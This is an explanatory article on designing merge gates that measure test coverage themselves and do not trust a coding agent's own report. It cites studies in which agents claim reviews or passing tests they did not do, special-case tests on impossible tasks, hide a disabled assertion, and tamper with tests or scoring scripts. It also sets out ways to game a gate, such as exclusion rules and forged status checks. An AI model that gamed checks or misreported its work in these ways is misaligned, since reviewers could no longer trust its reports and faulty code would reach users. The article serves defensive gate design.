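# Merge gates for AI-written code: measured test coverage instead of the agent's own report

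## What a merge gate decides and where its evidence comes from

Most software projects keep one shared main copy of their code, which developers do not normally edit directly. Instead, they work on a parallel copy, called a branch, and then open a pull request, a proposal to bring the branch's changes into the main code. *About pull requests*, a help page from the code-hosting site GitHub, lists catching bugs before they reach the main branch as one reason to work this way. A merge gate is a rule, enforced by software, that decides whether a pull request may go in. Its evidence is usually some mix of automatic test results and a reviewer's approval.

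People used to write nearly all pull requests, but now the author is often a coding agent, an AI model that edits files, runs commands and submits code changes with little supervision. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes one that works in its own temporary environment, where it can read the code, change it and run the tests. It writes the commit messages and can open the pull request. According to GitHub, it then adds the person who set the task as a reviewer. GitHub lists improving test coverage among the tasks it suggests giving the agent.

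### From the edit to the merge

Suppose an online shop runs on a Python program with 200 executable lines, not counting comments and blank lines. The owner asks a coding agent to make shipping free on orders of €50 or more. The agent rewrites the function that calculates the shipping charge, then writes a test.

A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program under known conditions. This one calls the function with an order of €60 and checks that it returns zero. That check is called an assertion. If the function returned €4.90, the assertion would fail and so would the test. A test with no assertion still runs the code, but it passes as long as nothing crashes. The shop's tests together make up its test suite.

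The agent saves its work as one or more commits, each a recorded snapshot of the project with its own identifier. The latest commit on a pull request is the head commit, the version that would enter the main code.

When the pull request opens, a build server starts a process called continuous integration, or CI. As GitHub describes it, the server watches for new commits, builds the code, runs the tests and shows the results in the pull request. The job usually starts on a new virtual machine. In GitHub's example, the machine copies the repository (the project's files and their history), installs the testing software and runs the commands. Because the machine is new, only what the agent committed carries over from its own environment, not software it installed or uncommitted files it left there.

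In the shop's case the server also measures coverage, which GitHub's *Code coverage reference* defines as the number of lines that the tests execute divided by the total number of lines. The tests in the example execute 184 of the 200 lines, so coverage is 92%. A separate tool does the counting, usually Coverage.py for Python. It records which parts of the program run, then examines the source to find parts that could have run but did not. Its documentation shows a sample report for a project with two files. The tests missed 4 of the 20 statements in one file, for 80% coverage, and 6 of the 56 in the other, for 89%. The total is 87% because the tool pools the statements instead of averaging the two percentages. The report also lists the line numbers that no test reached, which are often more useful than the percentage.

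Test coverage measures only whether code ran during the tests. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) describes a developer who had an agent rebuild an internal dashboard from scratch and found a file with 100% statement coverage but no unit tests for its functions. The coverage came from one large test of the whole application that happened to run them.

When the run ends, the server attaches its result to the commit as a status check. GitHub's *Status checks* lists eight possible conclusions, including success, failure, timed out and skipped. The check blocks a merge only if the team has marked it as required. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the pull request then cannot merge until the check is successful, skipped or neutral.

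A coverage figure can be a requirement of this kind. Since June 2026, GitHub (2026) has let teams block a merge when coverage falls below a minimum percentage or drops too far below the main branch's figure. Teams can set either rule or both. The feature is in public preview and has a trial mode that shows what it would have blocked. If the shop requires at least 90% coverage and allows a drop of two points from the main branch's 93%, the agent's pull request meets both conditions with 92%.

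A team can also require a certain number of approving reviews, or none. GitHub can merge a pull request automatically once it meets every requirement. So depending on the settings, the free-shipping change can go in after a careful reading, after one click, or without anyone looking at it.

### Three sources for one number

The agent also wrote the description at the top of the pull request: "All tests pass, coverage 92%."

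The agent has therefore written the code, the tests and the report of their results. Suppose it misread the request and made shipping free only on orders above €50. A customer who spends exactly €50 is then wrongly charged for shipping. The test with the €60 order still passes, and the faulty line counts as covered because the test executed it. The agent's report is true, but the change is defective. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* treats tests that confirm faulty behaviour as a much harder problem than weak tests, and sets it aside. Coverage cannot solve that problem. A more basic question, which comes before the quality of the tests, is where the 92% came from.

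The coverage figure may come only from the agent's message. The agent was able to run the test suite, and quite possibly it did so and copied the figure faithfully. It may also have run the suite before its last edit, run only the new test file, or run nothing. The message would look the same in every case. A gate that compared the number in the description with 90 would be performing a self-attested check, which is a check that relies on a value chosen by the party being examined.

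A report file that the agent committed is more persuasive because it looks like machine output, and usually is. Coverage tools save their results in files; Coverage.py can produce plain text, HTML, XML, LCOV and JSON. An agent that runs the tool in its own session can commit the resulting file along with the code. But the file is ordinary text, and anyone who can edit the repository can edit it. Even an unaltered file can be out of date, because it describes the code as it stood when the tool ran, and later commits can change the code without updating the file. A gate that only reads the file therefore doesn't verify that the tests execute 184 lines of the head commit.

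A coverage report that comes in with the agent's commit is easy to overlook as a source of evidence, because coverage services work from files. The percentage that GitHub displays on a pull request comes from a report in Cobertura XML format, which an earlier step has uploaded. Codecov, which collects and displays coverage results, explains in *File search* that its uploader searches all directories by default for files with the customary names, though a team can switch that search off. Such a search may not distinguish a report that the build server has just produced from one that the agent committed.

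The third possibility is that the gate ran the tests itself. In the example workflow that GitHub publishes for Python, the server checks out the head commit so that the line numbers in the report match the lines in the proposed change. It installs the project and the coverage tool, runs the whole test suite with the tool switched on, then writes a new report and uploads it. A comment on the pull request then shows the overall percentage compared with the main branch, and a breakdown by file. The agent supplied the program and the tests, but the server measured the coverage by running them.

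Declared coverage is a figure that the agent states, or that comes from files or settings the agent can write. Measured coverage is a figure that the gate obtains by running instrumented code, which records the lines that execute, under settings the agent cannot change. The message and the committed file are both declarations. The file's figure has more decimal places, but the agent could have produced either one without running the tests on the code that is about to merge.

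A figure the agent declares may be accurate, but the agent's report alone is not enough to verify it. Similarly, a customs officer cannot verify a traveller's form without inspecting the suitcase.

The definition's clause about settings matters because settings can change the coverage figure. Coverage.py lets users exclude code they don't care about, which is reasonable for generated files, for example. But if the 16 lines that no test reaches in the shop's program are excluded, coverage rises from 184 out of 200 to 184 out of 184, or 100%, without anyone writing a test. So even a fresh run on a clean server yields a declared figure if the agent was free to change the settings for that run, which are typically stored in the same repository as the code.

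Agents do write coverage workflows, and GitHub encourages it. GitHub's *Code coverage automatic enablement in Code Quality settings* (2026) announced in August that a team can have an agent draft the whole workflow, from building the code to uploading the report. The draft arrives as a pull request for people to review before they merge it. An agent can draft the workflow without a problem if a person reads it and the agent can't change it afterwards. The problem would be an agent that could alter the workflow in the same pull request the workflow is meant to check.

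The source of the check mark matters, as it does for the coverage number. GitHub warns that anyone with write permission to a repository can set the state of any status check in it, unless the team has specified the one app whose result it will accept.

The agent's own test runs are still useful. The dashboard developer kept the type checker, the test suite and the coverage tool running throughout the coding session so that the agent could notice and correct its mistakes. The developer then ran the same checks again on the build server's clean machines, which gave everyone else a reason to believe the result.

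### Why so much now rests on the gate

Developers have always been able to write code, tests and an optimistic description of their own change, and teams managed largely because a colleague read the change before it was merged. Such review is getting scarcer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company's own labels attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, and the median pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

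Total volume rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated review by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviews with at least one written comment fell from roughly 39% of pull requests to 21%, and silent approvals held steady at about half. At the worst point, one in ten merged pull requests that received careful review took longer than about 114 hours from first commit to merge. Late in the period, the company began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval instead.

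The study covers one company, which was unusually keen on AI tools and set no limit on what its developers could spend on them. The researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound. Developers also chose when to start using the tools. In the most conservative of the main comparisons, AI accounts for a rise of about 1.5 times, and other changes over the same months account for the rest of the doubling. Reviewers had twice as much to read whatever the cause. The study did not find that thinner review let through much more bad code. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones stayed flat or fell slightly, although that measure misses defects nobody has noticed yet.

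The figures do show how much code can be merged unread. By April 2026 about a third of this company's pull requests had no human reviewer. For those, only the developer who had started the agent, or an automatic check that happened to examine the right thing, could keep a mistake out of the main code. Tests probably get even less attention than the code they accompany. The dashboard developer, who let an agent write an entire test suite without much oversight, does not recommend leaving tests unread, but thinks it unrealistic to expect people to keep reviewing all of them.

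## How accurate agents' reports of their own work are

When no person reviews a pull request, the agent's description may be the only account of the work that anyone reads. In 2026, several research groups compared such descriptions with logs of what the agents had done. Most found frequent errors, but the rates varied widely with the task, and the errors were of different kinds.

If the online shop's agent writes "All tests pass" without having run them, the statement is false. If it ran only the new test file, leaving that out misleads anyone who takes the statement to cover the whole suite. The misread €50 threshold is an honest mistake, only in the sense that the report matched what the agent had seen, even though the code was wrong. Better training might make agents' statements more truthful, but it wouldn't remove honest mistakes.

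### Reports from real projects

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 repositories for cases where the developer objected to something the agent had done. These cases became less frequent over time, but a growing share of them involved inaccurate reports by the agent.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, reviewed the transcripts behind 1,221 of the passages that Tang and colleagues had marked as inaccurate reports. They kept a case only if the user had challenged a statement about the work and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. They compared each disputed claim with the original request and the records of the work, counting a later check only if it concerned the same code under the same conditions. They could classify 339 claims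 from 258 cases, and the records could not settle 56 more.

Of the 339 claims, 235 (69.3%) overstated the success of the task. Most often, in 110 claims, the agent said something was complete when a required part was missing. In 71, the code did not handle a condition that the agent said it handled, and in 56, the agent took a real edit or a partial check as proof that a feature worked. The agent also misreported an action, a quantity or the result of a check in 45 claims, gave a faulty technical explanation in 42, and credited work to the wrong source, file or version in 28. A few claims fall into more than one category.

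In one case, an agent had to update a pull request that came from a contributor's fork, a separate copy of the repository. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But it had pushed the branch to the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the fork. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent had not made anything up, but the tests had passed on code that was not in the pull request.

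In another case, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a single line with the number of files checked and a note that the tool had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean," although that line showed only that the checker had run. A later run found a formatting error.

Users challenge only the errors they notice, so cases like these can't show how common the problem is. To measure that, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample, which yielded 435 reports. In 162 of them (37.24%), they found at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support, and 57 reports had three or more such claims. They did not count a claim as unfaithful just because the agent had run no test for it. Some of the errors did little harm, such as a wrong file count in an otherwise usable comparison. The developers in the sample had opted into logging and worked in public repositories,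 so the rate inside companies could be higher or lower.

### Claims to have read everything

Sessions from real projects vary so much that it is hard to compare models. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models the same five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check on whether a payments service was ready for release. Each task had 100 to 519 files to review. For the eight commercial models, the researchers confirmed that all of a task's files fit in the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so those models didn't need to skip files for lack of room.

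The prompt asked each agent to state how it had scoped its review. The researchers then used the log to identify the files each agent had opened, with a lenient standard that counted a file if a single line unique to it had reached the agent. For each run that left files unopened, a language model compared the final report with these findings and decided whether the agent had claimed a complete review, left the gap unmentioned or admitted it. The researchers repeated this judgment eight times per run, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of runs.

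Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. The table shows what they reported in those runs. Each model had 100 runs in total, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had 40 because it refused the three tasks that involved code.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a complete review | Left the gap unmentioned | Admitted the gap | Misleading reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59% |
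| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 42 | 5 | 10 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 42 | 15 | 10 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 95% |
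| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96% |
| All models | 774 | 409 | 213 | 152 | 80% |

Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim, but it usually didn't mention the gap in its review. A study that counted only false statements would have ranked it as the most truthful of the twelve models. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or falsely claimed that its review was complete.

In one security audit, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files but told the user that it had read the full source, roughly 2,300 lines across about 100 files. It also listed the parts of the program it said it had covered. The researchers had planted four security flaws in the code, three of them in files the agent never opened, and the agent reported none of the four.

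An omission can be harder to spot. In a release check, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, and so was every other number in its statement. But an agent can compile a file without reading it, and GPT-5.6-terra had opened only 136 of the modules.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed 77%. A candid report therefore doesn't indicate a thorough review, but its reader at least knows that the review was partial.

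These rates come from long, tedious tasks, which the researchers chose partly because smaller sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The study also omits the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Agents' reports were much more accurate on small tasks. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) covers 14 combinations of model and agent software working in small repositories, each with a shortcut that made the job look finished. In 12 runs each, most combinations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. The worst, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, did so twice. No single error rate applies to agents' reports, and a team that has found them reliable on small fixes may find them less reliable on a large review.

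### Tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating

A merge gate also has to deal with agents that make a check pass without doing the work. This is usually hard to prove, because someone must decide whether each pass was earned. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench*. They took ordinary programming tasks, each with a written description and tests, changed the tests to contradict the description, and told the agents that the description had priority. An agent that follows the description must fail the tests, so any agent that passes has cheated.

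In the shop example, the description would still specify free shipping on orders of €50 or more, but the test would pass only if a €60 order were charged €4.90 for shipping. Zhong and colleagues call this a one-off change because it alters a single expected value. In their other version, the conflicting change, the tests require two different results for the same input.

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three current Anthropic models on these tasks and kept the evidence where the agents could not edit it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120 (1.7%). All of the cheating was on one-off tasks, where Sonnet cheated on 39 of 90. No model passed a conflicting task.

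In every cheat, the agent wrote a special case into its code to give the wrong answer that the test required. Coverage doesn't catch this, because the test executes the special case. Held-out tests, which the agent can neither see nor edit, expose it if someone writes them from the original description. The agents often cheated early: across all 55 cheats Ghosh recorded in this part of the work, the median came at the model's fourth turn, and in 16 the agent wrote the special case before it had run any test.

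After each of the 55 cheats, Ghosh asked the same model for a final report on what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. The models disclosed the special case in all 55 reports. Before that request, Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it in any of their 52 cheats, while Haiku had mentioned it in two of its three. Sonnet and Opus had mostly written no text for the user, so these were omissions rather than false statements.

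Smyth and colleagues also asked agents to account for their work, and got many false answers. One possible reason their results differ from Ghosh's is that a special case is a single recent decision, whereas an agent has to go back through its log to find out which of 200 files it skipped. Ghosh's request also invited disclosure, and agents may reveal less in a report written without that invitation.

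Ghosh then tested whether adding one sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task, would reduce the cheating. Without it, Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 one-off tasks. It cheated on 8 of the same tasks when told that an AI reviewer would read the full transcript, on 6 when told that a person would review the work, and on 6 when told "This session is recorded." When told not to special-case tests, it cheated on 1. Sonnet passed 28 or 29 of 30 ordinary tasks under every wording, compared with 29 without the added sentence.

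Ghosh repeated part of the experiment and found the same effect. Sonnet cheated on 24 of the 60 tasks without a notice and on 6 when told that the session was recorded. In another variant, Ghosh offered Sonnet a second tool and falsely described the tool as unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 tasks and never used that tool to cheat.

A sentence like this takes almost no effort to add, so it is worth including. But Ghosh tested the full set of wordings only on Sonnet and only on single-function tasks. Zhong and colleagues had already found in 2025 that the effect of wording depends on the task. Strict instructions cut the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 92% to 1% on single-function tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on tasks that span several files, which are closer to a real pull request. Letting the agent stop and flag the problem for a person brought the rate on those larger tasks down to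 9%.

### Agents' checks on their own work

An agent can avoid cheating, report accurately and still deliver faulty code. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines agents that explicitly signal when they have finished a task. On one set of tasks, the agents reported success in 75.8% of the cases where they had failed. Such failures need not involve deception, since the agent may have tested its work and found nothing wrong.

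In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable agents' checks of their own work are. They ran ten models on tasks that an agent solves by typing commands. They identified the first complete solution in each run, rebuilt it in a fresh environment and graded it with the task's official tests. They then compared the grade with the result of the agent's own check.

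The agents checked their first solution 99.5% of the time but detected only 61% of the wrong ones. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but when it reported none, the solution was right only 52% of the time.

The second figure depends on how many of the first solutions were wrong, so an agent's passing tests are least reliable on the tasks it finds hardest. Suppose that 30 of 100 first solutions are right. At the average rates Luo and colleagues found, the agent's check passes about 27 of those 30 and also about 27 of the 70 wrong ones, so only about half of the solutions that pass are right. If 80 of the 100 were right, the check would pass about 72 right solutions and 8 wrong ones, and about nine in ten of the solutions that pass would be right.

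The checks still help the agent. It repaired about half of the errors it detected. The share of correct solutions rose by an average of 25 percentage points from the first version to the last.

Other studies found similar weaknesses in agents' tests. *FeatureArc* (2026) covers features that agents build in stages. When the agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, the held-out tests also passed 52.7% of the time, hardly better than the 50.4% for all stages. If the previous stage had failed, the figure dropped to 24.5%. A likely cause is that agents who misread a request build the same misreading into their tests, as with the shop's €60 order. Better tests help only partly. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), a small model often ran the test file or module that contained the held-out tests. Even when its run passed, 28% of its changes failed the held-out tests.

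*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested what happens when nobody catches an agent's mistakes. It gave ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, sequences of 20 requests on the same project and ran held-out tests after each request without telling the agent the result. Agents introduced a new failure in 8.6% of requests, and each time they had submitted the work as complete. The next request failed about twice as often if it started from broken code. In about a quarter of the failures, the requested feature worked and only older functionality had broken, so a gate that ran just the new tests would have let the change through.

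At the end, 51% of the sequences passed every held-out test. That rose to 59% when, after each failed request, the agents were told only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the work. Evidently, the agents could fix some of these faults but had not known they were there.

Having a separate model check an agent's work improves results more than telling the agent to check more carefully. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of organising checks across seven models. Without prompting, the agents ran a check after only 6% to 14% of their editing steps before making another edit or finishing. Instructions at the start to verify the work raised the share of solved tasks by at most 4 percentage points on average. A separate model that inspected the result and ran its own checks raised the share by 4 to 10 points, depending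 on the set-up and the tasks. Rejecting the agent's first claim to be finished sometimes raised it by 6 points, but increased costs by roughly half or more.

### What a report is good for

In these studies, agents' admissions of problems were far more reliable than their claims of success. The errors they reported were usually real, and all 55 cheats were disclosed when Ghosh asked about them. It therefore makes sense to require a final report with every pull request and to ask specifically what the agent skipped, worked around or did not test.

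A good report can save a reviewer a lot of searching. In one of the reviews that Smyth and colleagues ran, Claude Opus 5 had to vet 240 mathematical proofs. It stated that it had read 74 of them line by line and named a group of 113 unread proofs as the main gap, so a reviewer would know where to start. Yang and colleagues recommend that every claim of success identify the version of the code it covers, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim and what remains unchecked.

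The agent's report is still unsuitable as evidence for the gate. In 5 of 40 runs in a later experiment by Ghosh, Sonnet had not yet run the tests when it reported that they passed, and they then failed. Sonnet corrected all five reports before it finished, but if a time limit had ended one of those sessions before the correction, the false report would have been the final one. A gate that relied on that report would have accepted failing code that it would have refused if it had run the tests itself.

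## Separating what the agent writes from what the gate reads

Even when the gate runs the tests itself, the agent might be able to change several of the gate's inputs, including the coverage settings. The first step in designing a gate is therefore to list everything it reads and work out who can write each item.

### Checks that the agent can answer for itself

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) formally defines a self-attested check. A check uses a function f to extract a value from a subject s, and passes if that value meets a criterion Q, that is, if Q(f(s)) is true. The check is self-attested if s can determine what f returns whether or not s has the property being checked.

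In the online shop, the subject is the pull request and the agent that wrote it. The property is that the tests execute at least 90% of the program's lines, and Q accepts any number from 90 up. If f reads the percentage in the pull request's description, the agent can make f return 92 by typing 92 there. If f instead runs the tests under a coverage tool whose settings the agent can't change, the agent can change the number only by changing the code or the tests.

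A self-attested check is unsound because a subject that lacks the property can still pass it. Q must accept at least one value, or nothing would ever pass the check. The subject controls f(s), so it can make f return that value. For example, a pull request whose tests execute 10% of the shop's program can pass such a check by claiming 92% in its description.

The proof is trivial, but such checks are hard to spot because the code that reads a value looks the same whoever controls the value. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe an example from their own software, which runs agents and logs each gate's verdict and identity. Each log entry contains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the previous one, so that later edits can be detected. According to its documentation, the function that recorded the gate's identity never took that value from the gate, but its first step was to do so. A gate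 could have given a false identity, and the hashes would have protected the false entry as well as a true one. The software already had the identity of the gate it had started, so the fix was to pass that to the function. Their general rule is "never ask the subject a question you can answer yourself". Two coding agents that had not written the software found this fault and two others of the same kind during a release audit.

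### What a coverage gate reads

In *Bounded Loops*, the person who sets up a task specifies in advance which files the agent may never write. These include the gate's code, its reference data and the settings that control which tests run. The table applies the same idea to a coverage gate. In the table, "maintainers" are the people responsible for the project.

| What the gate reads | Who may write it | Where the gate should take it from |
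|---|---|---|
| Product code | The agent | The head commit |
| Tests | The agent may add tests; changes to existing assertions need a person's approval | The head commit for new tests, the main branch for existing ones |
| Test settings, including files that the test runner loads | Maintainers | The main branch |
| Coverage settings | Maintainers | The main branch |
| Exclusion rules | Maintainers | The main branch; a person approves any new exclusion comment in the code |
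| Stored baseline (the main branch's coverage) | The gate | The gate's own earlier run on the main branch |
| Build workflow | Maintainers | The main branch, or a repository the agent can't write to |
| Gate code | Maintainers | A repository the agent can't write to |
| Report file | The gate | The current run, after deleting any report that came with the pull request |

The gate takes its settings from the main branch, so a pull request can't change the rules for its own check. If the shop adds a folder of code that the coverage tool should count, a maintainer approves the new setting in a separate pull request, and the gate uses it from then on. Exclusion rules are harder to enforce because many coverage tools let a programmer exclude a line by putting a comment next to it. The agent has to be able to edit the file that holds the code, so the gate must check the changes for new exclusion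 comments.

Agents occasionally change build workflow files. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, examined 33,580 agent pull requests in a dataset from October 2025 and found that 2,383 of them, or 7%, changed these files. Maintainers merged 68% of these, compared with 72% of the rest, and builds succeeded about equally often in both groups. Most of these changes were probably ordinary maintenance, which a complete ban would block. Requiring a person to approve them, about one pull request in fourteen, seems reasonable.

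Agents sometimes tamper with tests, at least during training. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) used an automated review to look for suspicious behaviour in a model's training runs on coding tasks. The review flagged tampering with the tests in 3.69% of runs and tampering with the software that ran them in 8.25%. Those runs succeeded less often than average (47% and 41%, against 60% overall), perhaps because the team had already closed some of the loopholes, or because the model tampered more on tasks it couldn't solve. The rates may be quite different for finished models in everyday use.

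Loading the checking code from somewhere the agent can't write is an effective defence. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, asked agents to improve a machine-learning program's score and let them edit the script that computed it. The agents tampered with the scoring in half of the runs. When the researchers computed the score with a clean copy of the script from outside the agent's workspace, none of the tampering affected the result. The median run took 25% to 31% longer, but the increase was only about 2% when the agent made no edits. The models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, are weak by today's standards, so the 50% rate is weak evidence about current agents, but the defence works the same way however capable the model is.

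The clean copy did not stop scripted attacks that read the test data during training. Stopping those attacks required a separate restriction. Similarly, a gate with held-out tests has to prevent the agent from both reading and changing them.

A line saying "do not touch the coverage settings" in the rules file that many agents read when they start work would be easier to add than this separation, but agents may not all apply it the same way. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a 278-word rules file with four coding agents on up to 20 small repositories. One rule required a safeguard against processing the same request twice, which sometimes conflicted with another rule to do exactly what the task asked. Three of the agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex CLI added the safeguard where the task hadn't asked for it, and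 its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed when more than half of the hidden tests failed.

Dhuri also put a filter in front of a mock service. One of the three agents tested there, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, sent 11 forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, and the filter blocked them all. A scripting error prevented Dhuri from comparing how often unfiltered agents would have broken those limits with and without the rules file, so the study doesn't show that such files fail to restrain agents. But it does show that agents can read the same file differently, which is reason enough to enforce the permissions in the table with software.

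### When the agent needs to edit existing tests

Tests are the hardest input to protect because writing them is part of the agent's job. Suppose the shop has a test checking that shipping on a €60 order costs €4.90. If the owner asks for free shipping on orders of €50 or more, a correct change makes that test fail, and the agent has to update it. An agent that broke the shipping charge by accident could remove the failure with the same kind of edit.

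An alarm for every edited test file would be almost useless. In Dhuri's main experiment, agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps (88%) because the tasks asked for new tests. A narrower screen checked for three signs of tampering: assertion lines removed from an existing test file, a marker that tells the test runner to skip a test, and a version that passed its own tests but failed the repository's original ones. It found only removed assertions, 101 lines across 45 steps (9%). Even a removed assertion isn't proof of tampering, because correcting an expected value also removes the old line.

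Test edits are common in larger projects too. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) studied 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories. About 60% changed test code, whether or not an agent was involved. Among pull requests of similar size in the same repository, those involving an agent were more likely to add tests and less likely to modify or delete them. The odds of a modification were 24% to 30% lower, depending on the kind of work. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't settle whether agents weaken tests more than developers do, because one bad edit to an assertion can matter more than many harmless edits.

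The strictest way to handle existing tests is for the gate to overwrite them with the main branch's copies before the run, so that nothing the agent did to them can affect the result. This suits work that should leave the program's behaviour unchanged, such as making it faster. But the gate would block the shop's free-shipping change, because the restored test still checks for €4.90. Benchmark designers can avoid this problem by preparing the new expected results in advance. In *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), for example, agents upgrade software through successive versions, and when a new version changes a result, the hidden tests for that step already check for the new one. Someone reviewing an ordinary pull request rarely has such tests.

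The gate can instead run the main branch's tests on the new code, then the tests in the pull request. If an old test fails and its edited version passes, the gate can show a person both expected values. The shop's owner would see that shipping on a €60 order had gone from €4.90 to zero and could approve the change in seconds. The drawback is that much of the suite runs twice. None of Dhuri's 504 steps would have needed a person to review such a change, though reviews would be more common in a project that often changes existing behaviour.

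Separate runs miss one way of weakening a test, however. If the agent deletes an assertion that the new code still satisfies, both runs pass. Once the pull request merges, the main branch has the weaker test, and a later change can break the behaviour that the assertion checked without failing that test.

A team can close that gap by requiring a person's approval whenever a pull request changes or removes an existing assertion. In Dhuri's experiment, this rule would have stopped about 45 steps, while a rule covering every edit to a test file would have stopped 445. The difference matters for teams like the one He and colleagues studied, whose reviewers were already overloaded. The rule also has to cover shared helper functions and test data, because changing those can weaken an assertion without altering its text.

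For most projects, the best choice is probably to let agents add tests freely, but to run the old and new tests separately and ask for approval when an old test fails or an existing assertion changes. Restoring the old tests makes sense when the task is not supposed to change behaviour.

All of this requires a reliable list of what changed. A repository can contain Git settings that hide edits, so *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, captures changes without relying on the repository's own settings. A merge gate should do the same.

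### How Truthgate keeps its evidence separate

Ghosh's experiments on cheating used the Truthgate set-up. Its main computer, the host, handles each task as follows:

1. The host starts a container, an isolated environment with its own files. The container has no network access, its system files are read-only, and it has limits on memory, processor use and running time.
2. The agent works inside the container, where it can run anything and edit the visible tests. A program on the host records every command and file operation that the agent requests, along with the result, and adds a cryptographic signature that exposes later changes.
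3. The host stops the container and only then copies out the agent's files. Nothing the agent left running can alter the copy.
4. The host runs the tests on this copy in fresh containers. It also runs the task's original tests, which the agent never sees in that form.
5. The host computes a verdict and signs it together with hashes of the evidence.

Anyone with the records and the signer's public details can check the signatures and recompute the verdict. Ghosh did this for all 1,275 signed verdicts from one study, and each recomputed verdict matched the signed one.

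A build server can act as the host for a merge gate. Truthgate did not measure coverage, but the gate can run a coverage tool in step 4 with settings from the main branch. The gate doesn't need the log of the agent's actions to compute coverage, but the log helps people judge whether the agent's own test runs were reliable. In three runs, the signed record showed that Sonnet disabled the assertion it couldn't satisfy, ran the tests and then restored the assertion, which left no trace in the final files.

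It's important to stop the agent's processes before taking the copy. Zeng and colleagues attacked early versions of their own benchmark's checking software and found that a process left running could change a score. They now stop the agent's processes before computing the score, and they send the score through a channel that the agent's code can't write to. They also rebuild each program from source instead of trusting compiled files the agent left. The rebuilt program runs under a restricted user account that can't write the result or read the expected answers.

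Another precaution is to limit what reaches the checking environment. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) transfers only a listed set of output files from the agent's workspace, then checks that the task is still solvable. That check matters for merge gates too, because a list that leaves out a necessary file would make the gate reject sound work.

### What still has to be trusted

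Ghosh trusts the host and assumes the signing keys never leave it. The records can't prove that assumption, so an outsider has to take Ghosh's word for it. A company that runs its own gate similarly has to trust its build server and the people who administer it.

The isolation also has to be set up correctly, which is easy to get wrong. Dhuri's agents worked in containers that could reach only the model vendor's service and a local mock, but the set-up accidentally left four vendors' access keys in every agent's environment. One agent printed all four keys when it listed its environment, though no agent used another vendor's key.

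Even when the record is intact, the software that reads it can misinterpret it. One of Ghosh's scoring programs treated the exit code of a whole series of commands as the test result, so it counted a pass if the tests failed and a later command succeeded. Partly for this reason, it misclassified four of the five cases in which Sonnet had reported passing tests too early. Ghosh found the fault by reading the signed records, then corrected the program and scored the same records again.

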